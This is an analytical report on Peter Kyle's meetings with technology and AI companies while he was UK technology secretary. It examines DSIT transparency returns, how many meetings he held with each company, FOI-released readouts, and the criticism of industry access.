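# Peter Kyle's meetings with technology and AI companies as UK technology secretary, 2024–2025

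## The transparency returns and how to read them

Peter Kyle was the United Kingdom's Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology from 5 July 2024, the day after Labour won the general election, to 5 September 2025, when Keir Starmer, then prime minister, moved him to the business and trade department in a reshuffle and replaced him with Liz Kendall. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) funds research and makes policy on artificial intelligence, data, online safety, telecoms and space. Since July 2024 it has also run the government's central digital services. A large technology company can therefore have several kinds of business with DSIT at once. Microsoft, for example, is both an investor that ministers want to attract and a supplier of software to the government.

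Much of what the public knows about Kyle's contacts with technology and AI companies comes from five transparency returns, the spreadsheets that a UK department publishes each quarter to list its ministers' meetings with outside people and organisations. Each entry gives the minister, the date, who the minister met and the purpose. An entry naming a single company is a one-to-one meeting, however many of its staff came, and an entry naming several organisations is a group meeting. A roundtable of five companies is one meeting but five attendances, so counting meetings and counting attendances can give quite different totals.

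### What ministers must disclose

Paragraph 8.13 of the Cabinet Office's *Ministerial Code* (2025), the rulebook that the prime minister issues to the government, commits departments to publishing details of ministers' outside meetings every quarter. It also asks that a private secretary or other official attend any discussion of government business. If a minister discusses business without one, at a party or on holiday, the minister should report anything significant to the department afterwards. The Code is not a statute, and the prime minister is the final judge of breaches. Its current text dates from October 2025, just after Kyle's time at DSIT, but the quarterly duty is older. The campaign group Unlock Democracy was already checking departments against it in *What's going on with the Ministerial Transparency Reports?* (2024).

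The Cabinet Office's *Ministers' overseas travel and meetings* (2025) sets out the working rules for meetings from October 2024 onwards. Departments must list official meetings with outside organisations, whether in person or by video, and phone calls that replace a meeting. If in doubt, the department considers whether the minister discussed government business or policy and whether the contact used government resources. The entry should name the organisation and not its representatives, but departments must name media proprietors, editors and senior media executives and list every meeting with them, even a social one. The stated purpose should identify the main topic and any policy affected, and the Cabinet Office discourages phrases such as "introductory meeting" and "general discussion".

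These rules exclude many contacts between ministers and companies. Meetings at party conferences normally count as political and need no entry. Speeches, tours and receptions need one only if the minister had a substantive discussion there. Departments also leave out meetings about services they are buying, which can include meetings with companies that sell cloud computing or software to the state. They may omit a meeting if disclosing it would engage certain exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act 2000, including the one for commercial interests. The duty to disclose covers only meetings and calls, so exchanges of emails or text messages do not appear.

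### Advisers and officials

The rules are looser for the people who work with ministers. Among civil servants, the Cabinet Office's *Senior Officials Transparency Guidance* (2024) covers permanent secretaries, directors general, finance and commercial directors, and directors responsible for the government's major projects. Other officials can meet a company without a published entry.

Special advisers, the political appointees who work directly for ministers, declare gifts, hospitality and meetings with senior media figures, and DSIT (2025) describes its advisers' returns in those terms. All three advisers in DSIT's return for April to June 2025 have a "Nil Return" beside their names, as do all six in the return for the following quarter. These entries mean only that none of the advisers declared a meeting with a senior media figure. They do not show whether the advisers met anyone else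 from outside government, including technology companies.

The Guardian illustrated the size of that gap in 2026 when it reported that Varun Chandra, Starmer's business adviser in Downing Street, had held 16 undisclosed meetings with executives of Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle, Apple and Meta. The meetings ran from October 2024 to October 2025, covering most of Kyle's term. At least four of them included discussion of regulatory reform, and redacted minutes suggest that Chandra agreed to help Oracle's top UK executive meet Starmer. The newspaper needed 12 months and four Freedom of Information requests to obtain this information. The Cabinet Office refused a request for all of Chandra's outside meetings as "vexatious".

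Downing Street replied that meeting businesses was a core and expected part of Chandra's job. That is a reasonable defence of the meetings but a weak one for not disclosing them, since ministers have to declare equally routine meetings. Chandra did not work for Kyle, so the report is not evidence about Kyle's own access, but the same exemption covered Kyle's advisers.

Oddly, a lunch with an adviser appears in the public record if somebody else paid for it, but a meeting in the adviser's office does not. Geoghegan (2026) reported in *The 700 freebies* that ministers' advisers had accepted hospitality from companies and lobbyists more than 700 times since Labour took office, including 47 meals and invitations for Chandra. All of it was within the rules. In July 2026, the Ethics and Integrity Commission, a public standards body, recommended a register of all lobbying. That October, its chair,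 Doug Chalmers, wrote in *A trustworthy government must embrace openness* that momentum for reform had slowed.

### When the returns appeared

The Cabinet Office gives departments until the end of the following quarter to publish their returns. DSIT missed the first deadline that fell in Kyle's term and met the other four.

| Meetings held in | Due by | Published | Days after the quarter ended |
|---|---|---|---|
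| July–September 2024 | 31 December 2024 | 30 January 2025 | 122 |
| October–December 2024 | 31 March 2025 | 27 March 2025 | 86 |
| January–March 2025 | 30 June 2025 | 26 June 2025 | 87 |
| April–June 2025 | 30 September 2025 | 25 September 2025 | 87 |
| July–September 2025 | 31 December 2025 | 16 December 2025 | 77 |

These figures somewhat understate the delay, because a meeting at the start of a quarter takes about three months longer to be made public than one at the end. Kyle's first entries, for 9 July 2024, were published after 205 days, or almost seven months. Even when a return is published on time, a meeting can go undisclosed for nearly six months, as the Institute for Government pointed out when Starmer's government chose to keep the quarterly timetable.

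Unlock Democracy had called the timeliness and quality of the first returns under Labour a fair test of the new government's commitment to openness. On 19 December 2024, 12 days before the deadline, the Cabinet Office told an MP only that they would appear "in due course", according to UK Parliament's *Cabinet Office: Disclosure of Information* (2024). In the same answer, it gave 28 November as the day departments released the previous quarter's returns. The DSIT (2025) page for the first return lists both 28 November 2024 and 30 January 2025 as publication dates, so the earlier one must be a leftover. The government's data portal lists both of DSIT's 2024 returns with an update date of 29 September 2025, which readers could mistake for the publication date, though the returns first came out months earlier.

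The last two returns, which cover Kyle's meetings from April 2025 onwards, appeared after he had left the department. By then, Kendall was answering for DSIT in Parliament.

### One entry, and what a search misses

The entry for 25 October 2024 shows how the returns work and how they fail. In DSIT's *Ministerial meetings, October to December 2024* (2025), the name column for that day reads "Anthopi, Nividia, UC Berkley", evidently misspellings of Anthropic (the company behind the Claude models), the chip maker Nvidia and the University of California, Berkeley. DSIT gives the purpose as discussing the UK's technology and AI sectors, including regulation and investment, and uses the same wording for two other group meetings on the preceding days.

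On the definitions above, this is one group meeting with three attendances. A search of Kyle's entries for "Anthropic" misses it and finds only the company's one-to-one meeting on 20 December, giving one meeting for the quarter instead of two. A search for the correct spelling of Nvidia finds nothing in his entries for those three months, although its head of government affairs, Ned Finkle, appears on 24 October in a list of people without their employers. The row does not show whether the three organisations met Kyle together, how long they talked or what any of them asked for. Some of this is in readouts, the short internal notes that civil servants make of meetings, but the returns do not include those.

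Other names need similar care. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is "Open Ai" in one of Kyle's entries and "Open AI" in another. The name column for a roundtable on AI growth on 10 December 2024 lists 11 people and no organisations. One of the 11 is Nicola Mendelsohn, a senior executive at Meta. Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, appears under his own name alone in DSIT's *Ministerial meetings, July to September 2024* (2025). One entry in that return, for 20 August, has "Online Safety and Antisemitism" in the name column, which repeats the meeting's subject and doesn't identify the guest.

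Two of Kyle's entries have no name in the web versions of the returns. One is dated 9 July 2024, among introductory meetings with Apple, Amazon and Meta, and the other is dated 13 October 2024 and concerns investment in the UK. The missing name is probably Google. An entry for Feryal Clark, a junior DSIT minister, has the same blank, and its purpose is to hear from "Google's UK Public Policy lead". Apple, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft also each appear alone in the name column of Kyle's entries for these two quarters, whereas Google appears only with other names or as "Google/Youtube". A fault in the web display may be dropping cells that contain only the word "Google". This inference is stronger for 9 July than for 13 October, when Kyle met a much more mixed group of investors.

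Errors in other ministers' entries suggest that DSIT did not check the lists carefully. The 2024 return dates a call by the science minister, Patrick Vallance, to October 2025. Clark and another minister, Chris Bryant, both have entries for two roundtables on AI and copyright on 17 September 2024. Clark's entries list OpenAI with the technology companies, but Bryant's list it with the rights holders, next to UK Music and the Publishers Association. Someone probably split a long list in the wrong place, but a person relying on Bryant's entries alone would think OpenAI attended with the rights holders.

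DSIT sometimes corrects a return after publishing it. In the return for January to March 2025, it changed the dates of three of Vallance's meetings by one day each and removed a fourth meeting that he had not held as a minister (DSIT, 2025). None of the listed corrections concerned Kyle. DSIT did not correct "Anthopi" in the previous quarter's return.

The stated purposes vary as much as the names. Of Kyle's 42 entries in the first return, 15 begin with the word "introductory", although most of these also mention a topic. Six companies that he met on 19 and 20 December 2024 share one description, "Meetings to discuss the UK's position on AI and the US tech landscape". The six include Anthropic, OpenAI, the lender Affirm and the plant-breeding firm Ohalo Genetics, so the conversations are unlikely to have all been the same. Some later entries are much more informative. The entry for the AI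 company Cohere in DSIT's return for July to September 2025 notes that the meeting took place at a conference and mentions progress under a memorandum of understanding (MoU), a signed but not legally binding statement of intended cooperation with the government.

Other departments' returns have similar faults. According to Local Government Lawyer, three campaign groups examined returns from across government for the Ethics and Integrity Commission and found that descriptions were vague and had not improved in three years, and that meetings known from other sources were missing. A count from the returns is therefore best treated as a minimum for the meetings ministers should have declared, and only after someone has read each row.

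### The copyright dispute

The delays mattered most in the argument over AI and copyright. On 17 December 2024 the government opened a consultation on letting AI developers train their models on published works without a licence unless the rights holder objects. The government preferred this opt-out exception, but many musicians, writers and publishers opposed it because it would leave them to police the use of their own work. Kyle met Meta on the day the consultation opened and Anthropic and OpenAI three days later. The consultation closed on 25 February 2025, and the return listing those meetings came out on 27 March, too late for anyone to cite it in a response. The Data (Use and Access) Bill, which was going through Parliament at the same time, dealt mainly with data sharing and digital identity and did not contain the exception, but members of the House of Lords used it to press for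 a duty on AI developers to disclose the works they train on. The Bill became law on 19 June 2025, a week before DSIT published Kyle's meetings for January to March.

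## How often Kyle met the companies, and on what subjects

The five returns that DSIT published contain 260 entries for Kyle. At least one of eight large American companies (Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia and Apple) appears in 55 of them, about one in five. Forty-one of these are one-to-one meetings and 14 are group meetings. Several of the eight often came to the same roundtable, so their attendances total 79.

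| Company | One-to-one meetings | Group meetings | Attendances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, with DeepMind | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Amazon | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| Microsoft | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| Meta | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Anthropic | 7 | 2 | 9 |
| OpenAI | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Nvidia | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Apple | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The table counts a company as present if the entry names it, even if misspelled. Google includes YouTube and the London AI laboratory DeepMind, and Amazon includes its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). The table leaves out Nicola Mendelsohn of Meta and Ned Finkle of Nvidia because DSIT listed them without their employers. Including them would give Meta six group meetings and Nvidia four. Google's nine include a doubtful case, a "diversity in tech" event on 12 March 2025 at which Kyle answered questions on stage.

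Google's lead in one-to-one meetings is also less certain, because five of its nine entries have no name in the web versions of the returns. In two of the five, dated 20 January and 31 March 2025, the stated purpose mentions Google, so the missing name is almost certainly Google. Attributing the other three, on 9 July 2024, 13 October 2024 and 24 July 2025, to Google is an inference. Without them, Google would have six one-to-one meetings, one fewer than Anthropic, but still the most attendances.

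Anthropic and OpenAI usually met Kyle one-to-one, while Amazon and Microsoft more often met him in a group. A company can press its own case more easily when no competitor or critic is present, so the one-to-one column is probably the better guide to access.

### From online safety to investment

Kyle took office on a Friday and met Apple, Amazon, Meta and probably Google the following Tuesday, 9 July 2024, to discuss the government's priorities on technology and online safety. He met DeepMind on 24 July and Microsoft on 1 August. In between, he and the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, met five of the eight companies, along with investors and trade bodies, at a Treasury breakfast on building the UK's technology sector.

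In response to the riots that followed the Southport murders, Kyle held separate meetings on 5 August with Meta, TikTok, X, and Google and YouTube about false and harmful information online. He also met Anthropic that day to discuss AI regulation, the work of the UK's AI Safety Institute and the government's forthcoming AI Opportunities Action Plan for building computing capacity and spreading the use of AI. On 14 August he held a roundtable on AI regulation with 19 organisations. Seven were technology companies, and the rest included universities, think tanks and two regulators, a wider mix than at most of his meetings on AI.

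By October the main subject was investment. On the 13th, the day before the government's International Investment Summit in London, Kyle had eight one-to-one meetings, including ones with Microsoft, Amazon and probably Google. He then flew to Seattle and San Francisco. According to the travel return by DSIT (2025), the trip ran from 22 to 26 October and cost £12,879. He had three group meetings there on consecutive days, which between them included all eight companies. He returned to San Francisco from 18 to 20 December, when he met Anthropic and OpenAI.

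Between 6 and 8 January 2025 Kyle held six meetings about the objectives of the action plan, which he launched on 13 January. He met Anthropic, the chip maker AMD, Microsoft, Google, AWS and the British data-centre company Nscale. All six sell AI models, chips or computing capacity, and so stood to gain if the plan increased demand for them. DSIT's return for the quarter (2025) lists no comparable series of meetings before the launch with people likely to be affected by AI.

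On 10 February, during the AI summit in Paris, Kyle had seven meetings: with the heads of DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, with two Amazon executives, and with Arm, Mozilla and the AI company InstaDeep. His third visit to San Francisco, from 18 to 23 March, has 13 entries over three days, including ones for OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia. DSIT (2025) lists a keynote speech at Nvidia's GTC conference among the purposes of the trip, which cost at least £16,000.

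In spring 2025 Kyle began holding separate meetings on electricity supply. He and the energy secretary jointly chaired the AI Energy Council, which met on 8 April and 20 June to discuss how to power the government's planned expansion of computing. According to DSIT (2025), Google, AWS and Microsoft attended both meetings, along with energy companies, the regulator Ofgem and the electricity system operator. These two meetings account for six of the 79 attendances. The three technology companies also attended an AI roundtable on 13 June, for which the name column also lists Varun Chandra, the Downing Street adviser. Two of the remaining group meetings, on 16 and 23 July, were about copyright.

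In 2024, the stated purpose of 10 of Kyle's 18 one-to-one meetings with the eight companies included online safety or false information online. In 2025, this was true of only one of 23, a meeting with Meta on 5 February. He still discussed online safety with Snapchat in May and TikTok in June, but with the largest companies he had moved on to investment, infrastructure and the use of AI in government.

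### The agreements

Several of the later meetings led to signed agreements. Kyle and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, discussed an upcoming MoU in Paris on 10 February, and Kyle signed it with the company three days later. The 11 April entry for OpenAI describes priorities that might lead to collaboration, and the 16 April entry covers public services and AI growth zones, areas that the government was choosing for new data centres. Kyle signed an MoU with OpenAI on 21 July, according to DSIT. The Canadian company Cohere had an introductory meeting in March and was discussing progress under its own MoU by 1 July.

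An agreement with Google also followed meetings with Kyle, but it is less well documented. He met the company on 20 January and 31 March 2025 about investment and the "digital transformation of government". He announced the agreement in London on 9 July, in *Peter Kyle’s speech at Google Cloud Summit London* (Kyle, 2025). He said that DeepMind would work more closely with DSIT's AI developers and that Google would help public bodies replace outdated systems. Google also aimed to train 100,000 public sector workers by 2030. Kyle said that the partnership could lead Google to invest hundreds of millions of pounds in public sector technology.

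Kyle's entries for 9 July list only Meta. Omitting Google is not necessarily a breach, because speeches and meetings about purchases are exempt. But DSIT listed the signings with Anthropic and OpenAI, so anyone relying on the returns would learn of those two agreements and not of Google's.

### How a few days shaped the totals

Kyle held 23 of his 41 one-to-one meetings on ten days: 9 July, 5 August, 13 October and 20 December 2024, and 6, 7 and 8 January, 10 February, and 19 and 21 March 2025. The three American trips and the Paris summit accounted for 19 of the 79 attendances, including four of OpenAI's eight. Quarterly totals therefore depend heavily on his travel and on when the government made announcements.

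| Quarter | All Kyle's entries | One-to-one with the eight | Group meetings with the eight | Attendances by the eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | 42 | 12 | 2 | 22 |
| October–December 2024 | 60 | 6 | 3 | 14 |
| January–March 2025 | 69 | 15 | 2 | 18 |
| April–June 2025 | 63 | 4 | 5 | 15 |
| July–September 2025 | 26 | 4 | 2 | 10 |

Kyle's trips do not explain every cluster of meetings. On 16 April 2025 he met OpenAI, Perplexity, Adobe, Arm and the investor Khosla Ventures, four of them Californian, but the only overseas trip DSIT (2025) lists for him that quarter was to Singapore in June. The meetings may have been by video, which the returns do not distinguish from meetings in person.

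Because the meetings were clustered, the totals look less like evidence of regular private access to Kyle. The clustering does less to answer the complaint about priorities, because the government chose to send him to San Francisco three times in six months.

### Whom else Kyle met

About four-fifths of the entries involve none of the eight companies. Within a week of taking office, and again in November 2024, Kyle met bereaved families campaigning for online safety. In February 2025 he and Starmer met Ian Russell of the Molly Rose Foundation, a charity named after Russell's daughter, who died after viewing harmful material online. The children's charity NSPCC has two entries and the Internet Watch Foundation, which works to remove child abuse images, has one. Ofcom, the online safety regulator, appears alone in five entries, one fewer than Amazon or OpenAI.

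DSIT's responsibility for science accounts for many of the others. Kyle met universities, the national academies and the Francis Crick Institute, a biomedical laboratory, often on the day of a Budget or spending announcement. He also met drug companies regularly, though none nearly as often as Google. AstraZeneca and Eli Lilly each met him alone twice, and about 30 manufacturers came to a roundtable on 2 April 2025.

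### The published counts

The best-known count is the Guardian's, from May 2025. According to City AM's *Peter Kyle hits back at claims Labour is too close*, the Guardian found that Kyle had met technology firms 28 times between July and December 2024, about 70% more often than his Conservative predecessor, Michelle Donelan.

The 28 is hard to reproduce exactly. The eight companies had 23 meetings with Kyle in those six months, or 25 with Mendelsohn's and Finkle's. Adding TikTok, X, Uber, Arm, the cloud company CoreWeave and the data-centre operator Equinix raises the 23 to 29, and the entries include many other technology firms, so 28 is too low for the whole sector. Attendances by Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft total 28 if Mendelsohn counts for Meta, but this may be a coincidence. On the same measure, Donelan's last two returns total 13, so Kyle's figure would be more than double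 hers.

The comparison with Donelan is more reliable when it covers meetings with all eight companies. DSIT (2024) lists nine such meetings for her in January to March 2024, and DSIT (2024) lists five more in the following quarter, 14 in total. Kyle's 23 is 64% higher, close to the Guardian's figure. Donelan's 14 is a minimum because the entries for three of her roundtables name no outside participants. A junior minister's entry for the same day and subject as one of these roundtables includes Google.

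However, Donelan's last entry is dated 21 May, the day before the prime minister called the general election, so her two quarters contain less than five months of meetings. Per day, Kyle met the eight companies only about 30% more often. He also met other people more often. The eight companies attended 23% of Kyle's meetings and 22% of Donelan's, excluding entries for journalists and media interviews. The Guardian was right that Kyle met the industry more often, but these figures give little reason to think he favoured it over other visitors any more than Donelan had.

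*UK Tech Minister "too cosy" with Google and Amazon* (2025), from the technology news site Tech.eu, used the next return to report a sharp rise in Kyle's meetings with Google, Anthropic, Amazon, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia, from ten in October to December 2024 to 15 in January to March 2025. The 15 match the return's entries company by company, if the two entries that leave the name blank but mention Google in the purpose were meetings with Google. All 15 were one-to-one meetings, but Kyle had at most six one-to-one meetings with those companies in the earlier quarter, so the ten must include group meetings.

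Each way of counting, applied consistently, shows a rise of a different size. One-to-one meetings rose from six to 15, or 150%. With group meetings included, the total rose from nine to 17, or 89%. Attendances rose from 13 to 18, or 38%, but only from 15 to 18 if Mendelsohn and Finkle are included. Tech.eu was therefore right that there was an increase, though its figure of 50% understates the growth in one-to-one meetings. In the next quarter, however, Kyle had only three one-to-one meetings with the seven companies.

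In *Revealed*, the investigative newsletter Democracy for Sale counted 161 meetings between July and December 2024, or about six a week, the largest published number. This total covers the whole government and consists of 90 meetings between ministers and Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta or Microsoft, 47 between those companies and senior officials at DSIT and the Cabinet Office, and 24 between ministers and two lobby groups, techUK and the Startup Coalition. Google had 46 meetings with ministers and officials.

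Kyle's entries contain 18 meetings with the five companies in that period, or 19 counting Mendelsohn's, so most of the 90 probably belong to other ministers. Adding up ministers' returns can also double-count events. For example, the AI regulation roundtable of 14 August appears under both Kyle and Feryal Clark. City AM's description of the total as "161 meetings with Big Tech" is imprecise, since the total includes meetings with the Startup Coalition, which represents young companies.

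### The criticism and the replies

Smaller British firms complained that the American companies were crowding them out. "Our voice is not being heard," Tim Flagg, chief executive of the trade body UKAI, told City AM. UKAI appears in none of Kyle's 260 entries, whereas techUK, whose members include the large American companies, appears in two. Kyle did meet individual British firms, including Wayve, Quantexa, Darktrace and Synthesia, and in July 2025 he had four meetings about running and expanding a technology company in the UK. But few of these firms saw him alone more than once, so Flagg's complaint has some support.

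Victoria Collins, the Liberal Democrats' technology spokesperson, made a similar point to Tech.eu and added that Kyle was socialising with companies that had been slow to make children safer online. The added criticism is unfair to some of the meetings, since four of his five listed one-to-one meetings with Meta concerned online safety or false information. It is fairer for 2025, when online safety almost disappeared from his one-to-one meetings with the largest companies.

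Gina Neff, a professor of responsible AI at Queen Mary University of London, told Democracy for Sale that many in civil society found this government harder to talk to about technology than the last one. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of AI on society, had one meeting alone with Kyle, while Anthropic had seven. In a debate on copyright, Caroline Dinenage, chair of the House of Commons culture committee, asked, "Who is really pulling the strings here?" Her question can't be answered from the returns, because a list of meetings is not evidence of who influenced whom.

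In similar replies to Democracy for Sale and Tech.eu, DSIT said it made "no apologies" for regularly engaging with the sector and would always act in the public interest. It also pointed to £44 billion of investment in AI over the previous year. In the Lords, the DSIT minister Maggie Jones said it was unfair and unfounded to claim that the government listened only to large technology companies. DSIT and Jones were both defending talks with the industry, which few critics opposed; the critics' complaint was about how much time was left for everyone else.

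Kyle came closer to answering it in his speech at the Google Cloud event. He pleaded guilty to the "crime" of meeting the sector 70% more than his predecessor and said that his job was to meet the sector, as well as bereaved families, regulators, company founders and the creative industries. He also overstated how often the 28 meetings took place, describing them as "around twice a week" when 28 in six months is about one a week.

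His most specific argument was that the public sector spends £21 billion a year on technology, yet hundreds of hospitals, councils and police forces were negotiating alone with companies that knew far more about the market. He wanted to bargain for all of them. That is a good reason for a technology secretary to meet Google or Microsoft, but outsiders have little chance of checking how well he bargained, because DSIT does not have to list meetings about what it is buying.

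## What the released notes of the meetings show

Journalists and campaigners have obtained papers for some of Kyle's meetings through Freedom of Information Act requests. Most are either readouts or the briefings officials write for a minister beforehand. The main releases cover only about 15 of his 260 entries, and requesters mostly asked about large technology companies, so these meetings may not be typical.

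### Amazon and the competition regulator

DSIT's entry for AWS, Amazon's cloud business, on 3 September 2024 gives the purpose as an introductory meeting on priorities "across tech, competition, and online safety", though Kyle had already met Amazon on its own on 9 July and at two group meetings. The agenda, in DSIT's *Response* (2024) to an FOI request, lists an announcement planned for the autumn, future investment in data centres and the public sector's use of cloud computing. Officials also prepared policy topics in case anyone raised them, including online safety rules, legislation on the most advanced AI, and investigations by the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator.

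The published purpose includes online safety, which was only a reserve topic, and leaves out investment, which was a main one. It also doesn't mention that Reeves, the chancellor, took part. On 11 September Reeves confirmed that AWS planned to invest £8 billion in the UK over five years. According to the government's press release, *Chancellor announces £8 billion Amazon Web Services investment*, she had secured the investment at a meeting the week before. That was probably the meeting on 3 September, although the agenda suggests an announcement was already planned by then.

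The FOI reply also came three months before DSIT published the return listing both Amazon meetings. DSIT's *FOI2024-00415* (2024) dates the request to 27 September and the reply to 25 October, the last of the 20 working days the Act normally allows.

According to the readout, as reported by Democracy for Sale, four AWS executives joined the call, and Kyle stressed his extensive contact with Amazon while in opposition, including a visit to Seattle. AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, then asked the two ministers for their views on the CMA, which was investigating both AWS's position in cloud computing and Amazon's investment in Anthropic. Kyle replied that the CMA was independent, but that he had met it and that ministers and their advisers were in regular contact with it. He called himself the "sector's champion" and said he "would advocate" for Amazon.

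The words "for Amazon" are the newsletter's, not a quotation from the readout. Kyle may have meant that he would speak up for technology companies in general, and a civil servant's summary may not record his exact words. Even so, it was unwise to say this to a company under investigation when its chief executive had just asked about the investigator.

Later that month the CMA dropped the Anthropic case. It said the deal did not meet the thresholds for review under UK merger law, which depend on the size of the target company's UK sales and the companies' combined share of supply. A minister's enthusiasm for Amazon has no bearing on that legal test. DSIT's return lists no meeting between Kyle and the CMA in the rest of September, and Democracy for Sale did not report that he took up Amazon's case with the regulator. He could have done so by email or through an adviser, which the return would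 not show. But the only evidence that he influenced the decision is that it came a few weeks after the call.

The cloud case went less well for Amazon. The CMA published a provisional decision on 28 January 2025, and AWS (2025) objected that cloud services made up less than 15% of IT spending and that competition was fierce. At an earlier hearing, AWS had told the CMA that some customers were moving from the cloud back to their own equipment, according to the *AWS hearing summary*. In July 2025 the inquiry group nonetheless concluded that competition in the market was not working well and recommended that the CMA consider using its new digital-markets powers on AWS and Microsoft. In October 2025 a member of the Lords was still asking whether ministers would encourage the CMA to act rapidly, according to an exchange reproduced by Westminster Brief.

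There is better evidence that the government put pressure on the CMA in public. In January 2025 ministers replaced its chair, Marcus Bokkerink, with Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's UK business, reportedly to signal that they wanted the regulator to give more weight to growth. Gurr started as interim chair, and the CMA's *Growth and Investment Council meeting notes* (2026) still list him as chair in July 2026. Kyle took the same line after he became business secretary, telling MPs in November 2025 that the priority was to conduct investigations "with cognisance of growth", according to Beyond the Vote's *Committee oral evidence* (2025).

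Rosa Curling, co-director of the legal campaign group Foxglove, told Democracy for Sale that Kyle was "acting as the honourable member for Silicon Valley". She was particularly alarmed that he was ready to side with the companies against the CMA. DSIT defended regular contact with the sector, including on "smart regulation", but did not address what Kyle had said to Garman. AWS did not answer the newsletter's questions.

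### DeepMind's "sense check"

On 24 July 2024 Kyle spent 25 minutes with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and about six DSIT officials. The meeting's published purpose was an introductory discussion of AI opportunities and safety. According to the readout obtained by Democracy for Sale, Hassabis agreed to act as a "sense check" from industry on the government's work on "AI opportunities, legislation and safety". They also discussed using AI in public services, particularly health.

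The return covers the subjects reasonably well but omits legislation and any indication of the role Hassabis accepted. According to the newsletter's headline, Kyle asked him to take the role, but the part of the readout it quotes records only that Hassabis agreed. In January 2025, Hassabis received a formal advisory role in the government's AI plan.

A minister with no technical background has good reason to consult Hassabis, who knows far more about AI than most people in government. But a law on advanced AI would apply to DeepMind, so Hassabis has an interest in how strict it is. Kyle also heard about safety from an independent scientist, Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, at meetings on 29 July and 4 September. The released notes do not show that Hassabis was the only person checking the legislation, which would have been more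 worrying.

### Anthropic and OpenAI in early 2025

Tech.eu's *Anthropic met UK tech secretary every month in Q1* describes papers covering several meetings between January and March 2025. Anthropic's policy chief, Jack Clark, met Kyle on 6 January and 21 March, and Amodei met him on 10 February. Anthropic had requested a meeting with both Kyle and Starmer. Tech.eu does not report who asked for OpenAI's meeting.

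| Meeting | Purpose in DSIT's return | Further details reported by Tech.eu |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 10 February | Upcoming MoU and the UK's AI ecosystem | The Paris AI summit and the direction of later summits |
| OpenAI, 10 February | AI ecosystem and UK AI policy | Digital government, the UK digital wallet and the GOV.UK app |
| DeepMind, 10 February | AI ecosystem in the UK and AI policy | Digital inclusion; Kyle asked for a further talk about artificial general intelligence |
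| ElevenLabs and Synthesia, 11 February | UK AI landscape, skills and business environment | Use of AI in the public sector |

In the OpenAI row, the published entry "UK AI policy" omits the two public services discussed, a digital wallet and a government app, and might suggest a conversation about regulation. OpenAI's July MoU also covered public services. No published purpose for Kyle's meetings that quarter mentions artificial general intelligence (AI that can match humans at any task), which came up in the request to DeepMind.

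Anthropic and Kyle also discussed energy demand. The topic does not appear in any of the company's four entries that quarter, although it does in the entries for Nvidia, the chip maker Groq and the data-centre company Vantage. Electricity is a large part of the cost of running AI. The Social Market Foundation, a think tank, estimates that powering a 100-megawatt data centre costs four times as much in the UK as in the US, according to Tech.eu.

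In one of the Anthropic meetings, Kyle explained why the government was renaming the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Tech.eu doesn't give the date of that meeting. Kyle announced the change publicly on 14 February, so Anthropic heard about it before the public did if he explained it at either of the earlier meetings rather than on 21 March.

Matt Clifford, the government's AI adviser, attended the OpenAI, DeepMind and Arm meetings on 10 February and the one with ElevenLabs and Synthesia the next day. DSIT didn't list him in its entries for these meetings, although it named people from government, Vallance and Starmer, in two of Kyle's other entries that quarter. Democracy for Sale had earlier reported that Clifford held almost 500 private business interests, mainly in technology and AI.

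In *Minister discussed £2bn deal to give ChatGPT Plus to all UK residents*, Mitchell (2025) recounts a Guardian report that Kyle and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed giving everyone in the country the paid version of ChatGPT. The claim came from two anonymous people familiar with the meeting, not from released papers. They said the idea came up during Kyle's visit to San Francisco. The deal would have cost up to £2 billion, or about £29 per resident, when a subscription normally cost $20 a month.

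DSIT lists the purpose of Kyle's 19 March meeting with OpenAI as AI, digital infrastructure and the digital transformation of the public sector. The national subscription that the Guardian reported they had discussed doesn't fit easily under any of these. The government said that it did not "recognise these claims", while OpenAI said it wanted to "democratise access to AI" but neither confirmed nor denied the talks. The Guardian also reported that Kyle never really took the idea seriously, so it may have been only a passing suggestion.

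### Meta, Microsoft, Blair and the Information Commissioner

In April 2025 someone asked DSIT for the papers on five of Kyle's early meetings: Amazon and Meta on 9 July 2024, the CMA on 16 July, the AI regulation roundtable on 14 August, and Microsoft on 10 September. DSIT's *Response* (2025) lists briefings for all five and readouts for Meta, Microsoft and the CMA. It also links to the Amazon readout, which DSIT had already published. It lists no readout for the roundtable.

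The release names Meta's representative as Nick Clegg, a former deputy prime minister who was then the company's head of global affairs. The return lists only "Meta", as the rules require. Some companies send people whom ministers already know from politics, which a list of organisations does not show. DSIT says the Microsoft meeting covered collaboration on AI opportunities and digital safety, a more informative description than the "introductory" label on the company's previous meeting.

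Kyle met the CMA a week after his first meeting with Amazon and seven weeks before the call with Garman. He was presumably referring to this meeting when he told Garman that he had met the regulator. DSIT says its purpose was to discuss the government's priorities on competition and the technology sector.

Kyle met Tony Blair, the former prime minister, on 12 September 2024 "to discuss DSIT's priorities". This description is too vague to be of much use to the public, since a department's priorities can include anything it does. The entry doesn't mention Blair's institute, so it is unclear in what capacity he attended. The Tony Blair Institute works on technology policy and had other links with the department. openDemocracy's *Top civil servant boomeranged between government and Tony Blair Institute* reported that the institute had sent senior staff to work in DSIT. These links don't make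 the meeting improper, but they are a good reason to want a better description.

Kyle's entry for a meeting with the Information Commissioner on 30 July 2024 gives a similarly bland purpose, "priorities for the government and ICO". The ICO, or Information Commissioner's Office, enforces data protection law and decides FOI complaints. *IC-403418-W1S8* (2025) records that the ICO holds information about a meeting with DSIT on that date relating to AI and text and data mining, the automated copying and analysis of large amounts of material, which AI developers use to train their models. The ICO withheld part of the information. It doesn't name Kyle, but the date matches his entry. Papers connected with the meeting therefore covered the subject more than four months before the government opened its consultation on AI and copyright, though this doesn't prove that Kyle discussed it.

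### What DSIT withheld

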